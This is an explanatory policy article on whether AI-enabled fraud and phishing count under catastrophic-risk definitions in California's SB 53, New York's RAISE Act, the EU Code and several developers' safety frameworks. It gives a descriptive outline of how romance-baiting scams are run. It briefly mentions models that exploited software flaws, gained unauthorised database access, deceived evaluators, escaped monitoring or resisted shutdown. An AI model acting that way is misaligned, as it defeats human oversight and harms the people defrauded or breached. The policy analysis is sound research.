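# AI-Enabled Fraud and Phishing in Catastrophic-Risk Definitions: The Dispute, the Evidence and the Effects on Policy

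## Fraud, phishing and catastrophic risk: the terms of the dispute

AI-enabled fraud is deception for gain in which the criminal uses an artificial intelligence system for part of the work, such as writing messages, translating them or imitating a voice. In AI law and company policy, catastrophic risk means a risk of harm above some threshold of severity. Each legislature, company or research team that uses the term sets its own threshold.

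California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The large developers also publish their own safety frameworks. The laws and frameworks mostly concern a few extreme dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Fraud costs victims billions of dollars a year, but mostly in small losses, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether it belongs among these dangers.

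### How the frauds work

Phishing means sending deceptive messages meant to make the recipient reveal information, click a harmful link or send money. Ordinary phishing is sent in bulk. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Common Phishing Attacks* describes a scammer who registers a web address resembling a real organisation's and sends thousands of generic requests. Spear phishing targets one person and uses that person's name, employer or job title to look genuine. Both kinds also arrive by text message and telephone.

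In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier and persuades a company's employee to pay a false invoice or send a real payment to the wrong account. Single losses can be very large. The FBI reported in 2020 on a ring that stole more than $120 million from two American companies.

Several kinds of fraud can use voice cloning, which is software that imitates a particular person's speech. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) mentions documented cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions, and others in which ordinary people sent smaller sums to an impostor posing as a relative.

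Romance-baiting scams (also known as pig butchering) take much longer. The scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim, then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues reconstructed the process from interviews with five victims and 145 insiders of the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal syndicates run these scams, often with trafficked workers. The paper divides the process into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

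The scam begins with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The recipient replies to say so, the sender apologises, and the two start chatting. During this stage, called the Hook, the operator finds out what the target does for a living and how he lives, and drops anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the next stage, the Line, the operator writes every day for weeks or months, asks how the target slept, reminds him to eat lunch, and occasionally mentions having made money from cryptocurrency. Once the target trusts the operator, a senior specialist takes over for the last stage, the Sinker. The target makes a small deposit on a fraudulent trading platform, watches it appear to grow, and may get some money back. The specialist then presses him to invest much more. When he tries to withdraw his money, the scammers invent fees and technical errors until he has nothing left or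 gives up.

A language model can handle most of the conversation in that story. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, which consist largely of scripted text conversation. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, chiefly to polish the tone of messages, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. None described a Line stage that ran entirely without people, which they attributed to trafficked labour still being cheaper than paying for access to a model (an observation about 2025 prices, which may not have lasted). Syndicates kept the Sinker stage for their best human operators because they did not want to risk wasting weeks of preparation. That stage also requires more than conversation, including a fake platform and a way to launder the proceeds.

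### Fraud on people, intrusion into machines

In ordinary fraud the criminal deceives a person into handing over money, while in an intrusion the criminal attacks a computer. Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) similarly distinguishes attacks on systems from attacks on users. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of both, but lists computer intrusion separately from fraud schemes such as romance scams and phishing.

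Phishing belongs on both sides, since it can lead to theft or to a network intrusion. A phishing link can take the victim to a fake site that captures login details or installs malicious software, according to a police notice from Montgomery County, Maryland. A thief with a stolen password might empty a bank account or enter the network of the victim's employer. In the second case, the email was the first step of an intrusion, and nobody has yet lost any money. Some campaigns seek access from the start. According to Tom's Guide's *FBI warns hackers are impersonating government officials in new vishing scam*, since April 2025 criminals posing as senior US officials have sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, largely to current and former officials and their contacts, to steal credentials or personal information.

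This overlap complicates any list of risks. Bengio and colleagues cover scams under AI-generated content and crime, and cyberattacks under a separate heading. Their discussion of cyberattacks mentions phishing for comparison but notes that it is out of scope. A definition of catastrophic risk that includes cyberattacks but excludes fraud will split phishing in the same way. An email used to start an attack on a hospital network could count, while a nearly identical email used to steal someone's savings would not.

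### From a definition to a duty

General-purpose models can be misused in many ways, and no developer can give each misuse months of specialised testing. A catastrophic-risk definition selects the few for which a developer must test before release, add safeguards, report incidents or, in some frameworks, hold a model back. Developers usually write the resulting rules as if-then commitments, under which the company takes certain measures if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability.

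California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines catastrophic risk and bases a series of developers' duties on that definition. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses the model against them, and what safeguards it applies based on the results. The developer must also explain how it reviews those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release the model. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results. If a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate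 authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law lets each company decide, in its own framework, when it must hold a model back, and then requires the company to follow that framework.

Each duty in this chain refers back to the definition. If a definition covers large-scale fraud, the developer has to work out how much its model would help a fraudster, decide how much help is too much, build safeguards to match, and publish what it found. None of those duties applies to fraud if the definition excludes it. The developer may still test for fraud and ban scammers' accounts, but it does so by choice or under some other law.

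The chain also affects what governments can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which officials may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law makes companies disclose evidence about risks in the meantime. Governments have to get evidence about harms outside the definition from other sources. In the United Kingdom, which has no legislative framework for frontier AI, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

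Some dispute that a model's capabilities are the right place to start. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents from a public database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to model capability. The database relies on press coverage, so it shows how harm happens more reliably than how often.

### Measuring the harm

Uplift is how much better, cheaper or faster a person can do a harmful task with an AI model than without it. The usual way to measure it is a controlled trial. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift into three kinds that also apply to fraud: an attacker may succeed more often, launch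 more attacks, or go after richer and better-defended victims. A scammer whose messages are no more convincing than before still gains a good deal if he can now send them in six languages to ten times as many people, but a trial that measured only how often recipients fell for a message would miss that gain.

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, older models or hired labour, already make possible. Unlike uplift, it takes account of the rest of the world, including defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk and uses spear phishing as an example. Filters in email services and operating systems catch such messages whether a human or a machine wrote them, so a model could make phishing emails much easier to write and still add little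 harm. It could also add a lot if the filters fail or the scam moves to a channel without any. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same approach for misuse risks generally, estimating the harm that would happen without AI and then the harm that AI adds. The harm without AI may be close to zero for a novel weapon, but fraud was already causing huge harm before chatbots existed, so the whole argument can depend on how much of today's total would have happened anyway.

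A severity threshold is the number of deaths or the amount of money above which a harm counts as catastrophic, and it varies widely between definitions. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave its panel examples of catastrophe that began at one million deaths or $100 billion. A $5 billion loss would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of the survey's examples.

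California's definition also requires a single incident to pass the threshold, so small losses from separate incidents cannot be added together to reach it. An aggregate approach would instead count the total of separate losses over a period such as a year. If 100,000 people each lost $15,000 to scams in a year, their combined losses of $1.5 billion would exceed California's threshold, but each loss alone would fall far below it. The rule is harder to apply if one gang uses one model to defraud all 100,000 people, because the statute does not define "incident" and the fraud could count as one incident or 100,000.

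### Why fraud fits badly

Fraud is common and leaves records. IC3 alone now receives a few thousand complaints a day, sorted by type of crime and with dollar losses attached. The catastrophes that legislators and companies wrote their definitions for are rare, very large and still mostly hypothetical. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) compares estimating their cost to pricing terrorist attacks that have not happened, which the US government already requires insurers to do. A threshold designed for such events does not fit fraud well, because fraud does its harm in small amounts every day.

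The contrast between hypothetical frontier risks and measurable fraud is not clear-cut. Ziosi points out that some frontier risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Fraud in general can be counted, but how much of it involves AI is much harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes occur or how serious they are, partly because embarrassed victims stay quiet.

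People who have thought about the problem tend towards one of three answers.

- Exclude: catastrophic-risk rules should cover only extreme events, because adding a widespread and mostly small-scale crime would draw testing and attention away from the dangers that those rules exist to prevent.
- Include: a harm that takes billions of dollars from the public is severe however many victims share it, so developers should have to test for large-scale fraud and guard against it as they do for other grave misuse.
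- Govern by other means: AI-enabled fraud deserves a strong response, but banks, telephone networks, online platforms and the police are better placed than model developers to stop it.

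## How laws and company frameworks classify AI-enabled fraud

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes one kind of fraud, and Meta's safety framework lists large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome. The other main laws and frameworks do not name fraud as a separate risk, although some use terms broad enough to cover it. Whether a scam counts often depends on details such as whether separate losses can be added together and whether a human took part.

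### Fraud in the state laws

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, the harm must meet the severity threshold and arise from a frontier model doing one of three things. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit certain acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

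Theft here includes "theft by false pretense", the traditional legal term for getting someone to hand over property by lying to them. Most scams fit that description, so California's list includes fraud if the model commits it without a human in charge.

A model can meet the list's definition merely by advising a human weapon-maker. Fraud counts only if no person is supervising it, so a model that advises a human fraudster does not meet the definition, however much money he takes. The same condition applies to cyberattacks, so the list also excludes a phishing email that a criminal writes with a model's help and uses to break into a hospital's network.

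The statute also defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should cover bank balances and cryptocurrency. It disregards information that a model outputs if much the same information is available outside foundation models. A generic scam script would probably fall under that exception, but a long conversation tailored to one victim probably would not.

The bill was broader in the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a draft that counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and covered theft by deception "with limited human intervention". A year-long romance-baiting operation would easily have been a scheme, and "limited" intervention could have included supervision by a few gang members. The draft also covered any model able to "conduct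 or assist in a cyberattack", regardless of human involvement. Help with the phishing email in the hospital example could therefore have counted, if the damage was large enough.

By the draft of 5 September, legislators had deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only a single incident. They had also replaced limited human intervention with no meaningful human oversight and dropped "assist" from the words on cyberattacks. However, they had broadened the definition in one respect by lowering the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from 100 to 50. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee listed narrower definitions among the changes but did not explain why "scheme" was removed. It also listed a new exemption for losses in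 the value of equity, so much of the damage from a fraud that worked by driving down a share price might not count. The governor signed the September wording into law on 29 September.

New York has adopted nearly the same definition. An amendment to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act replaced an earlier definition of harm with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page reproduces, has the same threshold, the same single-incident rule and the same words on theft by false pretense. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert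 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, does not require the harm to come from a single incident and includes no condition about human supervision.

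The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, so a developer could study large-scale fraud and either add it to its list or decide that it does not qualify.

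Of the four named risks, harmful manipulation comes closest to fraud. The Code describes it as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, by means that include deception and personalised targeting. This description fits a mass romance-baiting scam fairly well, but the Code's stated concern is democratic processes and fundamental rights, and at least one developer reads it that way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its practices under the Code. Its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, and none involves taking people's money.

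### Nearly the same criteria, different lists

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to meet legal requirements. It relies on its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its own decisions about the most serious risks. OpenAI was still applying the older framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

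The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold than California's law, defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many smaller harms.

A capability becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI must test for and guard against, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

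- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the level of harm in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

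Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in the same revision.

A footnote credits the criteria partly to Meta's earlier framework. The criteria in the second version of that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, are whether a risk is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is not a separate criterion, but the plausibility criterion requires a scenario that Meta can simulate. The last two criteria are worded almost identically in the two documents.

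Meta's framework includes fraud among its cybersecurity outcomes. The third outcome, Cyber 3, is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss "via scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". Its scenario mentions romance-baiting scams, phishing and impersonation, with AI automating work such as choosing victims, grooming them and moving the proceeds, at significantly less cost or time than anyone could manage without frontier AI. The framework also lists mass-produced spear phishing as an example of a capability that could lead to Cyber 1, a cheaper or easier cyberattack on an organisation. It therefore covers phishing both as a means of fraud and as a way into a network.

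The severity thresholds probably explain most of the difference between the two lists. OpenAI sets its financial threshold for severe harm at hundreds of billions of dollars, which very few frauds could approach. Meta requires harm that is "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" but gives no figure, so billions in scam losses might qualify. Fraud can meet the net-new criterion in both documents, because an old crime counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper to commit. Meta built its Cyber 3 scenario around that kind of saving.

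Cyber 3 fits the last criterion worst, because a long-form scam takes weeks or months and banks can sometimes recover a payment. Meta says some harms fail its criteria because they unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and that it handles them through other safety processes. It does not explain why scams belong in the framework instead. One possible reason is that each victim feels the loss as soon as the money goes, and a cryptocurrency transfer is very hard to reverse. However, someone at OpenAI could apply the same wording to the same scam and reach the opposite conclusion.

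Cyber 3 also lacks the numerical tests that Meta sets for its other cyber outcomes. For Cyber 1, and for Cyber 2 (automated discovery and use of serious software flaws), Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and tests the model on realistic attacks. For Cyber 1, one result that would confirm the high rating is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

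For Cyber 3, Meta's framework describes a procedure but doesn't specify a test or the score that would mean high risk. It also doesn't put a dollar value on "significant financial loss." Under the procedure, Meta staff and outside experts study how scammers operate, identify their bottlenecks, and ask whether AI could remove them. Meta will then design a test for each relevant capability and decide what score would count as high risk. If a model is rated high risk, Meta commits to release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, with evaluation results for every risk domain, so a Cyber 3 test and its result should appear there.

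### Theft as loss of control, and other near misses

OpenAI works with two definitions whose financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least two hundred, because it has had to account for California's lower threshold as well as its own. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it presented as an account of how its practices match new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

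OpenAI's legal framework covers the same four risks as the European Code. California's wording on crimes that a model commits on its own did not fit neatly under any of them, and OpenAI put it under loss of control. That category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's version omits California's phrase about false pretences, though theft presumably still includes it.

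This placement affects what OpenAI measures. Its levels for loss of control describe how well a model completes complex work alone, whether it can deceive its evaluators, and whether it can escape monitoring. A model that could run a fraud unaided would probably score highly on working alone. But none of the levels covers whether a model can win a stranger's trust or move stolen money, and OpenAI calls most of the levels exploratory. A model used for fraud might also be fully under the criminal's control, doing just what the criminal asked.

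The Preparedness Framework also partly covers AI-enabled fraud in one of its "research categories", which are separate from its tracked categories. OpenAI studies these risks but does not yet require the full set of tests and safeguards for them. The relevant category concerns models that can survive and copy themselves, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. Many small crimes can therefore be counted together, which California's single-incident rule may not allow. The total harm must still reach OpenAI's own threshold, and the model must be able to keep itself running as well as steal.

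Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not include fraud on its lists. Its June 2026 proposal for government rules, published with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would address biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The cyber portion covers software vulnerabilities and essential services such as hospitals. The proposal would leave states free to regulate other areas, such as consumer protection, which seems the most likely category for fraud.

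Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect in February, sets out the company's own commitments. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Other harms fall under Anthropic's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

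Google's list is harder to interpret. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse of Google's models for CBRN threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and dangers from automated AI research and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists this version, 3.1, as the fourth since May 2024. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google does not limit these contexts to politics, and a decision about one's life savings could be one.

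Google labels the manipulation level exploratory but has begun developing ways to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering. The researchers measured how attitudes had changed and what participants did. A developer could adapt this design to study financial deception, with suitable protections for participants.

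Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for risks that are "significant" but not severe. So far Google has used it only for CBRN threats and for risks from AI research and misalignment, though fraud might also seem to fit there. Even if a model did reach one of the misuse levels, Google may conclude that releasing it adds little risk when a rival's equally capable public model has few safeguards. This reasoning could matter a great deal for fraud, since writing a convincing message does not require the newest model.

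The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes scams without these difficulties because it surveys the risks of general-purpose AI for policymakers and imposes no duty on anyone. It groups scams with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as malicious uses, and it sets no severity threshold for inclusion. Bengio and colleagues could therefore cover a common crime and a hypothetical catastrophe in the same chapter without deciding whether the two deserve the same safeguards.

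### The texts side by side

| Text | Severity threshold | Counting unit | Listed risks | Where fraud falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident | CBRN weapons help; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone; evading control | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
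| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market; no number | None set | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation; others that developers identify | Not listed; could enter as manipulation or as an additional risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No single-incident rule | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not listed |
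| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Autonomous theft comes under loss of control |
| Meta, version 2 | Large-scale, devastating harm; no number | No single-incident rule; the scenario is a scaled-up scam operation | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological, loss of control | Listed as Cyber 3 |
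| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Most severe harms, such as existential threats; no number | No single-incident rule | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Not listed |
| Anthropic, June 2026 proposal | "Catastrophic" harm | Not part of the list of risks | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Not listed |
| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for some risks | Additional expected harm | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Not listed; could enter as manipulation |
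| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None | None | Broad survey | Under criminal use of AI-generated content |

### One $1.5 billion fraud under each text

Suppose a criminal group uses a single frontier model to take $1.5 billion from 200,000 people in a year, an average of $7,500 each. In a staffed operation, people would choose the victims, tell the model what to write, check its messages and move the money. In an automated operation, someone would give the model a goal and some starting funds, and the model would do the rest.

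OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes both operations on size alone. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, the group has taken less than 1% of that. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also excludes them, since a loss of $1.5 billion does not destabilise global systems. Anthropic's proposal for government rules almost certainly excludes the staffed operation. Whether it excludes the automated one is slightly less clear, because it describes loss of control as systems acting outside their developers' control, and a model working for criminals arguably does that. But the proposal seems to be about systems that nobody controls.

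Meta's framework could cover both operations. Cyber 3 requires only that automation make the scam much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so the model need not act alone. The automated operation very likely meets that condition. Whether the staffed one does depends on how many workers the model replaced. If the group still employs thousands of people and uses the model to polish their English, the saving may be too small. In either case, Meta would also have to judge $1.5 billion a significant loss, which it probably would.

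The EU definition does not formally distinguish between the two operations, but a developer might still treat them differently. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and smaller models can translate messages and draft replies, so a developer could reasonably argue that the staffed operation does not depend on such capabilities. That argument would be harder to make about a model that managed 200,000 victims for a year without help. Google would also have to judge, under its own framework, whether personal finance is a high-stakes context and whether $1.5 billion is severe.

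The staffed operation falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk because people supervised the theft, and it would still fall outside if the group had taken $15 billion. New York's law will also exclude it. So does OpenAI's legal framework, unless the company decides to treat financial scams as harmful manipulation.

The state laws leave open two questions about the automated operation, the first of which concerns oversight. They require that the model act with no meaningful human oversight, but they do not specify whose oversight matters or how much is meaningful. A gang leader who checks the takings once a week and tells the model to carry on is supervising it to some extent. The developer may also have staff who monitor accounts for abuse, and a lawyer might argue that this counts as oversight even if they missed the fraud.

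The other question is whether the year's thefts count as one incident. They could be separate incidents, because each victim had a separate conversation with the model, lost a separate sum and could report a separate crime. The drafting history supports that reading, since California's legislators removed wording that would have covered a long-running scheme. The argument for a single incident is that all the thefts followed from one instruction that one group gave to one model. If a model emptied 200,000 accounts in an afternoon, few people would call that 200,000 incidents, and the statute contains no reason to count the same thefts differently when they are spread over a year.

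The definition covers foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened. A large developer therefore has to decide whether to test for autonomous fraud under its framework before a court rules on whether the definition includes it. A court would probably rule on this only if California's attorney general, who enforces the law, sued a developer that had read the definition narrowly.

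## The case for keeping fraud out of catastrophic-risk definitions

Few people have argued in print that fraud should stay out of catastrophic-risk definitions. Holden Karnofsky comes closest in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He proposes criteria for "tripwires", which are capabilities that should require a developer to add strong safeguards or delay a model, and he uses fraud as an example of a danger that could fail to meet those criteria. Others have argued for narrow definitions in general, usually because they wanted to leave out algorithmic bias. Some of their reasons apply to fraud better than others.

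### Scarce staff, attention and power to delay

Karnofsky starts from the burden of preparing for a serious danger. A developer may have to make its model reliably refuse harmful requests, which was an unsolved problem when he wrote, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves with inside help. It may also have to withhold the model, which would deprive the public of its benefits. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), his earlier paper, presents tripwires as a way to avoid imposing these burdens on models that do not pose the danger.

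Karnofsky looks for threats that cheap measures cannot deal with, since a developer could take those measures immediately. The threat must also carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after society has responded to it. Six tripwires meet these criteria: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion and one for automated AI research. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies would bear much of the cost of a longer list.

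Albergotti (2024) also argues, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that no single body "has the bandwidth to focus on every potential impact of AI". He asks readers to imagine the US workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. In April 2024, four US senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) acknowledged a wide spectrum of AI harms but limited their proposal to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from the most advanced models. The proposal is set out in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

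The power to delay a release is probably the scarcest resource. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes risk thresholds as one of the few ways a company may be willing to turn down a release. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would let a government block a dangerous model, with penalties tied to the developer's global revenue, but it warns against making that power too broad. If the power covered any model useful to a scammer, the government could block nearly every model.

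If the official list has fifteen top priorities and does not rank them, a developer will have to rank them privately to decide which one to test first.

Not everyone thinks resources are that tight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies that would cover fraud alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a narrow focus risks "over-indexing on specialized thresholds at the expense of tackling current AI hazards". The two kinds of testing also need different specialists. A virologist who tests models for help with pathogens would not otherwise be studying romance-baiting scams, so they compete for money and management time more than for experts. Adding fraud would also bring a list of four risks to five, which is far short of covering every risk.

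Supporters of a narrow list can reply that an auditor can examine how a company handles fraud without delaying a release. This is a good reason not to let fraud risks delay releases, but a much weaker reason not to test for them.

### Harm that leaves time to respond

If someone releases an engineered pathogen, the first incident may be the catastrophe, and safeguards the developer adds afterwards come too late. Fraud usually consists of thousands of separate losses. Early victims complain, banks notice a pattern and tighten their checks, and the developer can close the accounts involved. Karnofsky suggests that early incidents might lead banks to invest more in fraud detection, some of it using the same advanced AI, which could reduce the threat "before overly significant damage can be done".

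Official and company criteria also include how fast a harm develops and how hard it is to reverse. The European Code lists both among its considerations for selecting systemic risks, according to Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for identifying capabilities that the company must prepare for in advance, and one is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

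OpenAI's wording does not specify whether "irremediable" refers to the victim's loss or to society's. Supporters of exclusion have to mean society's, because many fraud victims never recover their money. Road deaths are also irreversible, but they accumulate slowly enough for governments to respond with seat belts and speed limits. Karnofsky avoids the ambiguity by asking how much total damage would remain after countermeasures.

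It is less clear that the countermeasures would work, and Karnofsky offers the banks' response only as a possibility. Fraud was costing victims billions of dollars a year long before chatbots, despite decades of complaints, so feedback may stop losses from exploding but still leave them very high. His treatment of cyberattacks is also hard to reconcile with leaving fraud out. He accepts that defenders might eventually catch up with AI that finds software flaws, but includes the capability anyway because damage in the meantime could reach tens of billions of dollars a year. The same reasoning could apply to a wave of fraud that outpaced the banks for two years. However, Karnofsky concedes that the case for his cyber tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some of the others, so he could also restore consistency by dropping a cyber tripwire.

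In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes the criteria on different grounds. He accepts that it makes sense to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts, but he doubts that this will remain true of persuasion. OpenAI's original framework reserved its highest persuasion level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model would be extraordinarily good at fraud, but Mowshowitz worries more that the people it had persuaded would no longer want to stop it. He thinks OpenAI left persuasion out because it considers the problem "mundane and reversible", and he does not expect the problem to remain either.

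Mowshowitz also objects that the five criteria admit only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. He thinks this approach is doomed against systems that may find paths nobody has thought of. The original framework had a category for "unknown unknowns". Under the new one, OpenAI will revise the document once such a danger becomes known, and by then a sudden harm might already have happened.

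This criticism does not quite make a case for including fraud, which is among the best-known and most easily counted harms. Fraud is left out because it is not considered severe or irreversible enough. But OpenAI has removed the persuasion category, under which it would most naturally have tested for a superhuman ability to con people.

Supporters of the criteria can point out that a developer cannot build a safeguard against a danger it cannot describe. OpenAI's research categories could reasonably include dangers that are still hard to specify, but the company did not put persuasion there. Mowshowitz himself agrees that other teams at OpenAI, and society at large, should handle persuasion at lower levels of capability, and he does not ask OpenAI to put ordinary scams in the top tier.

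### Alarms that are always on

A threshold can guide decisions only if some models fall below it. Scammers already use ordinary chatbots daily, so if the threshold were set at meaningful help to a fraudster, every capable model on the market would cross it. Developers would then have to withdraw their products or, more likely, settle on a standard set of reasons for releasing them anyway. Staff who routinely override warnings about fraud may come to treat all warnings as a formality, including those about pathogens.

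OpenAI's first framework provides a small precedent for risk levels that are informative even though they trigger nothing. It had four levels, and the company allowed itself to release models at the second, Medium. Mowshowitz observes that every decent model would have been at least Medium by the time OpenAI revised the document and kept only the top two levels. He still regrets the change, because the lower levels helped people compare models and ask how dangerous Medium really was.

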